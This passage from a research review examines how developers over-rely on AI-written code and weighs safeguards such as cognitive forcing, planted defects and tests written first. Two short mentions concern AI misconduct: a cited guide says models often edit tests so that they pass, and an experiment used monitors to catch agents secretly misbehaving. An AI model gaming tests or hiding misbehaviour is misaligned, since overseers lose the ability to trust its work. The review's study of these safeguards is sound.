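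The studies also cover different situations. Rahman and colleagues asked about reviewing code that someone else submits, while the security experiments and the scientists' accounts involve people who asked an AI for code themselves. Reviewers of another person's AI code may worry that nobody understands it. In the survey, 29.3% said unclear ownership would make them stop reviewing an AI-authored pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. Someone who has just described a task to an AI may feel they understand the result, and they also want to finish the task. The same developer could therefore be strict when reviewing someone else's AI-written code but careless when checking code they requested themselves.

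Whether developers have in mind that an AI wrote the code may matter too. Every survey question about AI code reminded respondents of this, and so did the labels in the eye-tracking experiment. Reviewers at work often get no such reminder, because agents don't always leave a signature and developers may submit AI-written code under their own names. The lack of a reminder can't explain the results of the security experiments, though, since participants with an AI assistant knew where their code came from.

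People are also not very good at describing how they review. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants said that they reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't change. Others said that the label made no difference, yet gave the labeled code extra attention. People who are asked in a survey what they typically do may describe their more careful reviews. O'Brien and colleagues asked about a particular task and got much more modest answers, although scientists and professional reviewers may differ in other ways.

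Finally, a reviewer who distrusts the code still has to know where to look. When participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a silent defect, it was usually because none of their checks could have revealed it. Distrusting the code wouldn't have helped them if it had only led them to run more checks of the same kind.

Separating these explanations would require an experiment that measures what developers say, what they check and which defects they miss. Researchers could first ask developers how they review AI code, then some weeks later have them review both correct patches and patches with silent defects. The researchers would randomly label each patch as a colleague's work or an AI's, or leave it unlabeled. Developers would also request some patches from an AI whose output the researchers controlled.

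The researchers would mainly measure the share of wrong patches that developers approve. They would also need the share of correct patches that developers reject, because a developer who rejects more patches overall will approve fewer wrong ones without getting better at finding defects. Finally, they would record whether each check could have revealed the defect.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
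|---|---|
| Stated distrust doesn't lead to action | Developers who say they are stricter with AI code make no more useful checks on it than other developers do |
| A label prompts attention | Developers catch more defects in a patch labeled as AI-written than in the same patch without a label |
| Longer viewing doesn't help | Developers spend longer on patches labeled as AI-written but catch no more defects |
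| Survey answers describe best practice | Developers check both human and AI code less carefully than they said they would |
| People are stricter with other people's AI code | Developers catch fewer defects in patches that they requested themselves than in the same patches from a colleague |

More than one of these could be true. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, the nearest existing experiment, counted both kinds of mistake and found no reliable difference between code labeled as human-written and code labeled as AI-written. This is evidence against a large effect of labels, at least for small revisions that a reviewer can accept with one click. The experiment compared only these two labels, so it can't show how people treat unlabeled AI code.

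Khojah and colleagues may already have some of the missing data, because their participants commented on each file and chose whether to approve it. The researchers could count how many of the planted faults participants reported with and without the AI label. With 32 participants, they could probably detect only a large difference.

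## Workload, fatigue and loss of practice

A developer who checks AI-written code carefully today may not keep it up for a year. Patches can arrive faster than reviewers can read them, long stretches of checking are tiring, and people who stop writing code may lose the knowledge that made their reviews useful. Most experiments on these slow processes last an hour or two, so the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence about single reviews.

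### More code for the same reviewers

Shen and colleagues mention a developer who made as many pull requests in three days with a coding agent as in the previous three years without one. They also cite a 91% rise in review time on teams with high AI adoption, a figure from Faros's *AI Productivity Paradox Report 2025*. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed records from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters in which developers used AI least with the two in which they used it most. When they used AI most, developers merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger.

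If both increases applied to the same team, its reviewers would have about five times as much changed code to read (1.98 × 2.54). They probably did not also spend 91% longer reading each pull request, because their total review time would then have almost quadrupled. The 91% probably measures how long a pull request stays in review, including time spent waiting for a reviewer. It is therefore evidence that reviewers are overloaded, not that they read more closely. If reviewers spent the same total hours on five times as much code, they would spend a fifth as much time on each line.

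The report's evidence on quality is mixed. Developers produced 9% more bugs each but completed 21% more tasks, so there were about 10% fewer bugs per task. The code also had fewer "smells" (signs of poor design) and better test coverage, although Faros had limited data on both.

The follow-up, Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), covers 22,000 developers, and its results look much worse. Bugs rose by 54% per developer and 29% per pull request. In *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, Faros' head of product marketing adds that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and that 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review, and attributes the delays to reviewers' workload rather than their speed. Skipping review was becoming rarer in the public projects described earlier, so company teams may be moving in the opposite direction.

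The most alarming figure, a 243% rise in incidents per pull request, is hard to reconcile with the 58% rise in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that the merge rate rose by 16%. Percentages averaged over different teams don't have to fit together exactly, but this gap is large.

Both reports are also correlational. A team's low-AI quarters will usually be its earlier ones, so anything else that changed over the two years could have contributed. In 2025, Faros reported only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which tends to make the overall results look more dramatic. AI agents reviewed 25% of pull requests in the 2026 data, but the published figures don't show whether those pull requests caused more or fewer incidents than the rest.

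*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is a better-controlled comparison. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, found 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They then compared how much each group changed, so that trends affecting all the projects would cancel out.

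Lines of code added rose by 281% at first, but the gain disappeared after two months. (The paper's introduction puts the jump in the first month, but a sentence in its results puts the 281% in the second.) The effects on quality lasted longer. On average, warnings from a tool that checks code for likely problems rose by 30%, and a measure of code complexity rose by 42%.

Most of the rise in warnings and complexity happened because the projects got bigger. Once He and colleagues allowed for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. Reviewers still have to understand the whole program, and a larger program with the same rate of problems has more of them. He and colleagues estimate that greater complexity slows later work, but that it would have had to triple to cancel out Cursor's benefit. They think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor,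 got frustrated and stopped using it.

The study provides little evidence about overloaded reviewers, because many of these projects had few reviewers, if any. The median project had three contributors, and at least a quarter had no more than one. Cursor's agent was new at the time, and today's agents can do far more without help, so the gain in output might now last longer than two months.

There is some direct testimony that people check less when they are short of time. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that when rushing, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done." Another said they stopped examining the AI's work once they knew it was doing a good job. Neither needed to believe that the AI was infallible to stop checking, and the same was true of the students who flew Skitka's simulator.

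### Why checking is tiring

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and they described moving from doing the work to supervising it. Because they wrote less code, checking took up a larger share of their effort, even if they reviewed no more code than before. *Balancing AI tensions*, from the software delivery research program DORA, calls this a "verification tax", meaning that developers spend the time they saved on writing code on auditing it.

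Some developers say that AI creates more work than it saves. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* reports interviews with 21 practitioners at one company. One felt obliged to do more because AI made more possible, but was still accountable for every line: "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI." Scientific American reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found something similar at one American technology company, where employees took on more tasks and worked longer hours after adopting AI, and some began prompting it during lunch and breaks. Neither study can show how common this is.

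Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to measure the burden of checking in an experiment they presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. According to the summary in CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, 60 people worked on three Python tasks without AI and with three AI interfaces: suggestions in the editor, a chat window, and a structured way of writing requests. All three used the same AI model, so any differences between them came from the interface.

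People with AI had a lower workload, finished faster and got more right. But stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next, and an index of "verification load" partly explained the increase. The index combined failures, pauses, switches, rewritten code and the time before a program first compiled.

This is a sensible way to look for a hidden burden, but the index doesn't cleanly separate checking from other difficulties. A failed run can be stressful whether or not the programmer is verifying anything, and a tired programmer may pause more, so fatigue could be raising the index rather than resulting from the checking. The experiment took place mostly in a single session, with a small check the next day, so it can't show how someone feels after six months of reviewing an agent's pull requests.

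People may not notice the extra effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. They could ask Google's Gemini for help with three of the pieces. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention, so the delay measures mental load without anyone having to report it.

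Students took 11.2% longer to react to vibrations when they used AI, even though White and colleagues excluded the periods when students were typing. They also missed 7% of the vibrations with AI, compared with 3% without it. Yet they rated their workload about the same with and without AI. They did well on questions about the code either way, so the questions may have been too easy to show whether AI improved their understanding.

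Students answered these questions without the AI, but their reactions were still 6.9% slower after reading with AI than after reading alone. They may have been tired, or they may have understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer, since some said they had skimmed it or read Gemini's explanation instead. Half of the students rarely or never used AI models, so part of the load could have come from using an unfamiliar tool. The experiment measured load over a few minutes, not fatigue, and the students were not looking for defects.

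Fatigue can make a check not worth doing. In the invented billing example, another twenty-minute check after Opus approves the function costs $30 and is worth about $49 if it has a 50% chance of exposing a remaining defect. If the developer is so tired that the chance drops to 30%, the check is worth only about $29. A tired developer who skips it isn't over-relying on the AI by the earlier definition. But if the merge can wait, it makes more sense to do the check the next morning, when it will be worth about $49 again.

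### Skills that need practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described the third problem, loss of practice, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about operators of industrial plants. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the person learned how the process behaves by running it, and this skill fades without use. The person also has to take over in unusual situations, which demand more skill than routine operation did. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned by running it by hand, experience that their replacements won't have.

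The shop's developer knows, or once knew, that the database stores refunds as positive amounts. Someone who had written the refund code would probably remember this when reviewing the billing function. If an agent had also written the refund code, perhaps nobody at the shop would have learned it.

The comparison with industrial plants is imperfect because an operator may go months without taking manual control, while a developer may review code every day. Reading code closely provides some practice, but it may not maintain the ability to design a program or find the cause of a failure. These abilities matter for checking, since more skilled programmers caught more of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment.

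The best behavioral evidence on learning comes from an experiment that Anthropic researchers reported in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that covered the library's concepts, code reading and debugging. The group with AI access averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

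The researchers also watched how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
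| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by themselves, then handed over more and more | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who had no AI. The people in the first row had the AI write code, so doing that didn't rule out learning. People who relied on the AI to find and fix their mistakes did worst and were the slowest. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to learn a system by having an AI check their work on it.

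However, the groups are tiny, and people chose their own patterns. People who are already lost are more likely to keep asking an AI what is wrong, and curious people to ask for explanations. The difference between 50% and 67% is better evidence because it comes from comparing people with and without AI.

The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* notes that the experiment tested a chat assistant on a one-hour task. Coding agents need even less involvement from the user and could harm learning more. The article also credits Anthropic with publishing a result that could hurt its own business.

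*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar trade-off, in which students with ChatGPT performed better but retained less. These students rated a simple typing test as harder than their first programming task. They may have learned little partly because they had little to do. They also seemed to be exerting less effort by the third task, judging by pupil size, the measure that is hardest to fake, but this was one of many comparisons and only just significant. White and colleagues found the opposite effect on load, perhaps because their students had to understand existing code and not just produce an answer.

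In a study for the 2025 ASE conference on software engineering, researchers at Saarland University examined learning during programming by recording some students working in pairs and others working alone with Copilot. Useful knowledge was exchanged about as often in both settings. Copilot sometimes reminded students of details they might have overlooked, but they accepted its suggestions with less scrutiny than they gave a human partner's. This study also provides evidence only about behavior, and it included only 19 students.

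The evidence on critical thinking is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. A person who reports less effort may be thinking badly, or may have sensibly handed over a task that needed little thought. People can also misjudge how much effort they make, as White and colleagues' students apparently did.

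The nearest thing to evidence that existing skills decline also comes from self-reports. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." None of these experiments followed experienced programmers long enough to test whether such impressions are accurate. They show that people can fail to learn something new when an AI does the work, which is different from forgetting what they already know. Bainbridge's argument covers both problems, but the failure to learn may be the larger one for a team that keeps hiring.

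### Whether AI review frees attention for harder questions

The opposing argument is that AI leaves reviewers more energy for important problems. If an AI reviewer finds the rounding mistake and the badly named variables, the colleague reviewing the billing function can spend the time asking how the shop handles refunds. This would be a good division of labor, since AI reviewers are often good at finding textbook mistakes but bad at identifying unwritten requirements.

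Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that handing work to an AI saved effort and let them focus elsewhere. Participants in Fan and colleagues' experiment had a lower workload and got more right when they used AI. In a controlled experiment led by Borg (2025), developers extended code that others had written with or without AI. The researchers found no consistent signs that AI had made the code harder to maintain, but they did not rule out longer-term risks, such as developers producing too much code or understanding less of it.

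It may also be fine to lose some skills. Few programmers today can write machine code, because compilers translate their programs so reliably that they almost never need to. Bainbridge's irony applies only while people still have to step in when the machine fails. AI reviewers that approve nearly half of plausible-but-wrong patches are far less reliable than compilers, although they are improving quickly.

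When AI frees up people's attention, they may not spend it on harder questions. The students in Skitka's study did not get significantly better at their other task when a machine took over some of their monitoring. The employees in the Berkeley study took on more work. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while the agent was coding, which doesn't help the review.

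Whether AI checking gives reviewers more time for harder questions depends on how many patches they receive. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a week for 12 patches, or 30 minutes each, and spends 10 of those minutes on routine faults and 20 on harder questions. If an AI reliably takes over the routine part, all 30 minutes are available for the harder questions. But if the team then submits 24 patches of the same size, the reviewer has only 15 minutes for each, less than the 20 minutes the harder questions got before. The break-even point is 18 patches, an increase of 50%. In 2025, Faros reported a 98% rise in merged pull requests, which is well above that point, and the pull requests were also larger.

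## Safeguards and what they cost

Safeguards against over-reliance take up reviewers' time, which may already be short. A team that adopts one can usually estimate how much time it will take. But researchers have tested most of these safeguards outside programming, on people judging meals, mazes or heart sounds, so the team has to guess how much one will help with code.

### Who looks first

A team can start by having the tool hide the AI's comments on a patch until the human reviewer has read the code and recorded some findings. The reviewer then opens the AI's list and adds anything they missed. Tufano and colleagues proposed this order because developers who started with the AI's review commented on a narrower range of lines.

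Developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, generally preferred an AI assistant that gave its findings upfront. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten employees each review two of the company's pull requests with an assistant that could search the code and the written requirements. For one pull request, the assistant started with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it produced nothing until the reviewer asked a question, a design the researchers chose partly because of Tufano and colleagues' findings.

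Participants especially liked getting the AI's review first for large pull requests and unfamiliar code. One would also use it for small, low-risk changes and "let AI do most of the work." When they knew the code well or wanted full control, some preferred to ask questions as they went.

The researchers didn't count how many defects participants found, so the study can't show which order is safer. One participant worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Reviewers may not notice when this happens, so it may not affect which order they prefer.

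Besides the change in order, the second version lacked the summary that many participants valued, because the researchers encouraged people to ask specific questions instead. As a compromise, one participant suggested getting a summary, looking for problems unaided, and then asking the AI, "Are there any further issues?" This would help with an unfamiliar patch without directing the reviewer to particular lines. A developer quoted in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) similarly wanted an AI that raises issues "after/while humans are reviewing."

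Reviewers take longer when they read the code before seeing the AI's comments, because they have to look for routine faults that the AI could have found. No published experiment seems to have measured whether this order helps reviewers find more defects in code.

Experiments on other tasks have produced conflicting results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the first of two experiments, 150 people judged three cases each, and in the third case the AI contradicted the statements. Wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment.

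*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. In the study, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI correctly classified nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

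The order made no overall difference. In the last ten cases, people who had answered first actually did worse, with 52% right compared with 65%. Their initial answers were no less accurate than before, so they must have given up correct answers when the AI disagreed. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, and only 6 of the 48 reported without prompting that it had become less reliable. (The sound and the picture didn't match in the last ten cases, which may also have confused people.)

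An AI code reviewer contradicts people less directly. If the colleague reviewing the shop's billing function wrote "What about refunds?", the AI's list will probably not mention refunds. But the colleague might still delete the question after seeing a clean AI review. It therefore seems sensible to add a rule that reviewers can withdraw a recorded finding only after a check has settled it, not because the AI didn't raise it.

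The AI could also respond to the reviewer's notes instead of producing its own list. *AI help me think but for myself* compared the two approaches for investment decisions. An AI that built on people's own reasoning led to slightly better outcomes, while one that made recommendations took less effort to use and offered more new ideas. A code reviewer who hasn't thought of refunds needs the AI to bring them up, so the AI should probably respond to notes in addition to doing its own review.

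### Cognitive forcing

Hiding the AI's answer is an example of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think about a problem before or while they see the AI's answer, to keep them from accepting it by reflex. The best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), analyzed results from 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

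Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The results of these three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
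| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing made people less likely to follow it, but the effect was fairly small, at 0.36 standard deviations. The effect on finding the right ingredient was larger, at 0.66. Even so, people with forcing did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

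Forcing helped when the AI was wrong but didn't improve accuracy overall, so accuracy must have fallen when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% by these figures. In code review, this would mean fewer false acceptances but probably more false alarms.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but they didn't find the task harder or like the systems significantly less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective designs in this experiment as often frustrating or cumbersome, which goes somewhat further than these average ratings. More worryingly, people who liked a system more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a team judging such a safeguard only by user satisfaction may reject the feature that makes it work.

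The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. A team's least careful reviewers may therefore benefit least.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The AI explained its suggestions fully, partly or not at all. The partial explanations were meant to make people work out the rest. They reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared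 with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

No experiment seems to have tested cognitive forcing on professionals reviewing AI-written patches. The closest recent trial, *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), involved 18 novice programmers. Some used TestCompass, an AI tutor that recommends what to test but leaves the programmer to write the tests, and others used general-purpose AI. The TestCompass group spent more time and were more likely to run their tests and inspect the results. But the general-purpose AI group wrote more tests, usually covered more of the code and found their tools more helpful. Most differences in test quality could be due to chance, so the extra effort did not clearly improve the tests.

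Forcing learners to think through the code might do more for their learning. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) favors revealing each line only after the learner has explained what it needs to do. The researchers advise against making learners retype generated code, trace the values of variables repeatedly or sort through a mix of correct and incorrect code. Claude Code has a learning mode that leaves small pieces of a program for the developer to write, but according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, nobody has evaluated whether it improves understanding. Some people set their own rules, like a student quoted in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) who rewrote AI code and "made sure I understood it before I used it."

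### Explanations and warnings

An AI's explanation of why its code is correct should help a reviewer who would otherwise accept or reject the code without understanding it, but a persuasive explanation of wrong code can make over-reliance worse. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people relied too much on AI, especially when decisions were hard and after repeated use, and that common types of explanation didn't solve the problem.

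*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, many involving mazes, with 731 people in all. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem unaided. If an explanation draws a route through a maze, for example, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This finding fits the stopping rule for code, because a check that takes less effort is more often worth making. It may also explain why full explanations did better than partial ones in de Jong and colleagues' experiments.

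For the billing function, a list of one customer's entries and the resulting bill would be more useful than a paragraph about how the code adds up charges, which would take time to read and which the reviewer would still have to verify. A reviewer who sees a $25 refund and a total of $90 can find the mistake in a few seconds. Jarmak recommends deciding first which failures matter and then asking what evidence would reveal each one. Most of the extra work is in building these displays, which an agent can often do, although someone still has to choose a customer with a refund.

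Warnings are easier to add but less promising. A tool might add "AI-generated code may contain errors" to every patch to remind reviewers to check. Skitka's experiment found no reliable benefit from a similar reminder, the word "Verify". Butler and colleagues tested an AI label that was only a line in the commit message (the note that accompanies a change). It didn't change how engineers rated the code. The author's seniority did affect their reviews, so they apparently noticed at least some of the information about the author.

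A warning that appears on every patch can't help reviewers decide which patches need more attention. A WirelessCar employee said that when a tool raises too many false alarms, "you miss the real issues because you start ignoring the feedback." Nobody seems to have measured how quickly warnings about AI-written code lose their effect. A specific warning, such as "No test includes a refund", might stay effective longer because it appears less often and gives the reviewer something to do.

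### Accountability and a second reviewer

People may check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another simulated-flight experiment, published in 2000. They told some students that they would have to justify an aspect of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

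What people are accountable for therefore seems to matter. Developers have a reason to look for evidence if they must justify each approval, and a reason to hurry if their manager counts merged pull requests. Justifying approvals also takes time, and a reviewer who fears blame may reject good patches to be safe.

There seems to be no comparable experiment with programmers. The nearest evidence is *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 448 Microsoft developers. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let an AI carry it out, even with a person approving the result. This finding is a correlation based on what developers said they wanted, and it concerns whether they delegate, not how well they check the work afterward.

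Many projects make a named person accountable. According to *Vibe Coding*, Linux kernel developers must label AI-assisted contributions with an "Assisted-by" line, and AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line with which a developer vouches for a contribution.

Adding a person's name to a patch takes almost no effort, but that person needs enough time to check the patch and enough authority to stop it. One person may not understand all of a large project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that the people who worked on a contribution should together be able to explain all of it. Independent auditors would question them without letting them use AI, and could delay the work if the contributors didn't understand it well enough. The audits are still only a proposal. They could reveal code that nobody understands, but would take much longer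 than adding a name.

Adding a second human reviewer costs more and doesn't always help. In Skitka's study, adding a student co-pilot didn't reduce errors. The co-pilots had other work to do and shared one automated aid with their partners. Two developers are in a similar position when they start from the same AI comments while working through their own queues.

Human reviewers contribute things that AI reviewers often don't. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI agents' comments were about improving the code or finding defects, while human reviewers also asked about testing, tried to understand the change and shared knowledge. Projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, since developers may ignore a good suggestion from a tool or accept a bad one from a senior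 colleague.

In the invented billing example, a second twenty-minute check after Opus approves the function is worth about $25 and costs $30. A second reviewer is worth paying for only if a defect would do more than about $6,000 of harm. The threshold is higher if the second reviewer tends to miss the same defects as the first. It should help keep the two reviews independent if the second reviewer records their findings before seeing anyone else's comments.

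### Feedback and planted defects

Reviewers rarely learn which wrong patches they approved, so they have little chance to correct their habits. A team can trace each defect that reaches production back to its pull request and show the reviewers what they missed, so that they can work out which check would have revealed it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more silent defects after seeing their first results, although practice or suspicion could also explain the improvement. Tracing defects takes time, and the feedback covers only the defects that someone eventually finds.

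Planting defects gives faster feedback. A team lead takes a correct patch, adds a defect that passes the tests, and sends it for review. The tool blocks the patch from being merged, and the lead reveals the defect after the review. This shows what reviewers miss, and knowing that some patches contain planted defects may keep them alert.

Planted defects can also help estimate how many real ones remain:

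real defects in total ≈ real defects found × defects planted ÷ planted defects found

If the lead plants 10 defects and reviewers find 5 of them along with 6 real ones, there were probably about 12 real defects, and about 6 remain. This assumes that real defects are as hard to find as planted ones. Real ones are often harder to find, because people can only plant defects they think of. A team that doesn't think of refunds, for example, won't plant a refund defect.

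Planting defects gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer misses them. A reviewer who receives two a month and misses 12 of the 24 in a year could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The estimate may be useful for a whole team, but it is a poor way to rank individuals. Each planted defect also takes review time that could have gone to a real patch, and reviewers may resent being tested without warning.

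No published trial seems to have tested whether planting defects keeps reviewers of AI-written code alert. A related method, *mutation testing*, plants defects to check the tests rather than the reviewers. A program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they would probably miss a real defect of that kind. In *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026), a case study of AI-written tests, developers used this method to discard ineffective tests before a person reviewed the rest. The method takes little human time, but tests that detect every planted change can still leave out a whole case, such as a refund.

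### Changing how the patch is made

Some safeguards apply before code review. One is to write tests from the requirement before the code exists, so the tests can't copy the code's mistakes. The developer chooses some inputs, works out the correct results and gives them to the agent with the request. The agent then writes code until the tests pass.

The evidence for writing tests before code comes mainly from AI models, whose tests catch more faults when written first than when written after faulty code. But in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), even the tests written first missed three-quarters of the faults. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) also recommends writing tests first, but warns that models often change the tests to make them pass. Developers should therefore prevent the agent from editing the tests, or at least check whether it has.

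*Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026), a plan for a new experiment, notes that little research exists on how people work with AI in this way. One exception is an experiment, published in 2024, in which 15 programmers tested TiCoder, a system that proposes tests and asks the programmer whether each one matches what they want. Those who used it were better at judging whether AI-written code was correct and reported less mental effort. A single example is probably easier to judge than a whole function. A programmer using TiCoder could confirm that a bill with a refund should come to $40, but only if the system proposed that case.

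Developers can also ask for two or three drafts before choosing one, which should reduce anchoring. The developer requests each draft in a new session, so that no draft influences another, then runs them all on the same inputs and looks at where the results differ. If one draft subtracts refunds and another ignores them, the developer learns that the request was unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence that the code is right than disagreement is that something is wrong, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If the request doesn't mention refunds, all three drafts may add them to the bill.

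No trial seems to have tested whether requesting several drafts helps programmers catch more defects or choose better solutions. The extra drafts take little effort to generate, but reading three versions of a large patch could triple the work. Comparing only their results is much quicker. This safeguard makes most sense for design decisions, where several solutions are reasonable and switching later would take a lot of work.

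An independent reviewer, whether a person or a model, may notice something the author overlooked. How much a different AI model helps depends mainly on how good that model is, and a new session with the same model is less certain to help. A person who knows how the shop stores refunds may add more than either, because they know things that aren't in the request.

Keeping patches small makes them easier to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites earlier research which found that the size and spread of a change affect reviewers' workload and how many defects they find. WirelessCar employees said that large pull requests led to delays and superficial reviews. This evidence comes mostly from human-written code, but there is no obvious reason why large AI-written patches would be easier to review.

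However, each patch takes some time regardless of its size. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure from Google that authors spend about 60 minutes of active work on a change between sending it for review and submitting it. If a quarter of that hour doesn't depend on the size of the change, splitting one patch into four adds 45 minutes of work for the author. Reviewers also have to switch tasks more often, and one WirelessCar employee estimated that even a three-minute interruption leads to 20 minutes of lost time. Reviewing the four parts in one sitting avoids most of this switching and makes it easier to notice defects in how the parts work together.

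### Matching scrutiny to the stakes

A team that applied all these safeguards to every patch would probably soon start ignoring them. It makes more sense to save the ones that take the most effort for patches that could do serious harm. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents and found that 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

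Some evidence suggests that concentrating human attention works better than spreading it evenly. Jarmak describes a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues in which automated monitors looked for AI agents that were secretly misbehaving. Sending selected cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having people oversee everything, when only 1% of harmless cases caused a false alarm. The gain could be quite different for ordinary code defects, which may be harder or easier to select.

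It is hard to decide which patches are risky. Size is a poor guide, since the refund defect can be a single line. An AI can help sort patches, but if it lacks the information that a function affects customers' bills, it may wrongly send the patch down the quick route. It seems safer to sort by what the code can affect, such as payments, access rights or stored data, and to treat doubtful cases as risky. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool that highlights risky regions within each file. This could save reviewers time, but it could also narrow their search, just as a list of AI comments can.

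Jarmak suggests using the approval prompt for a risky patch to ask for specific evidence. For the billing function, the question might be, "Which result shows that refunds reduce the bill?" A reviewer can tick "I have reviewed this code" without thinking, but can't answer this question honestly without looking at the results. Reviewers may still learn to enter meaningless text if the prompt appears too often. Jarmak also recommends allowing exceptions in emergencies, with a record of who skipped the check, why, and what still has to be done.

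### A risky patch and a trivial one

The shop's developer could combine several of these safeguards for the billing function, where a defect would cause $5,000 of harm, and skip most of them for the one-off chart script, where one would cause $50. The times below are rough guesses for small patches and count only human time.

| Step | Billing function | Chart script |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what a mistake could affect | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
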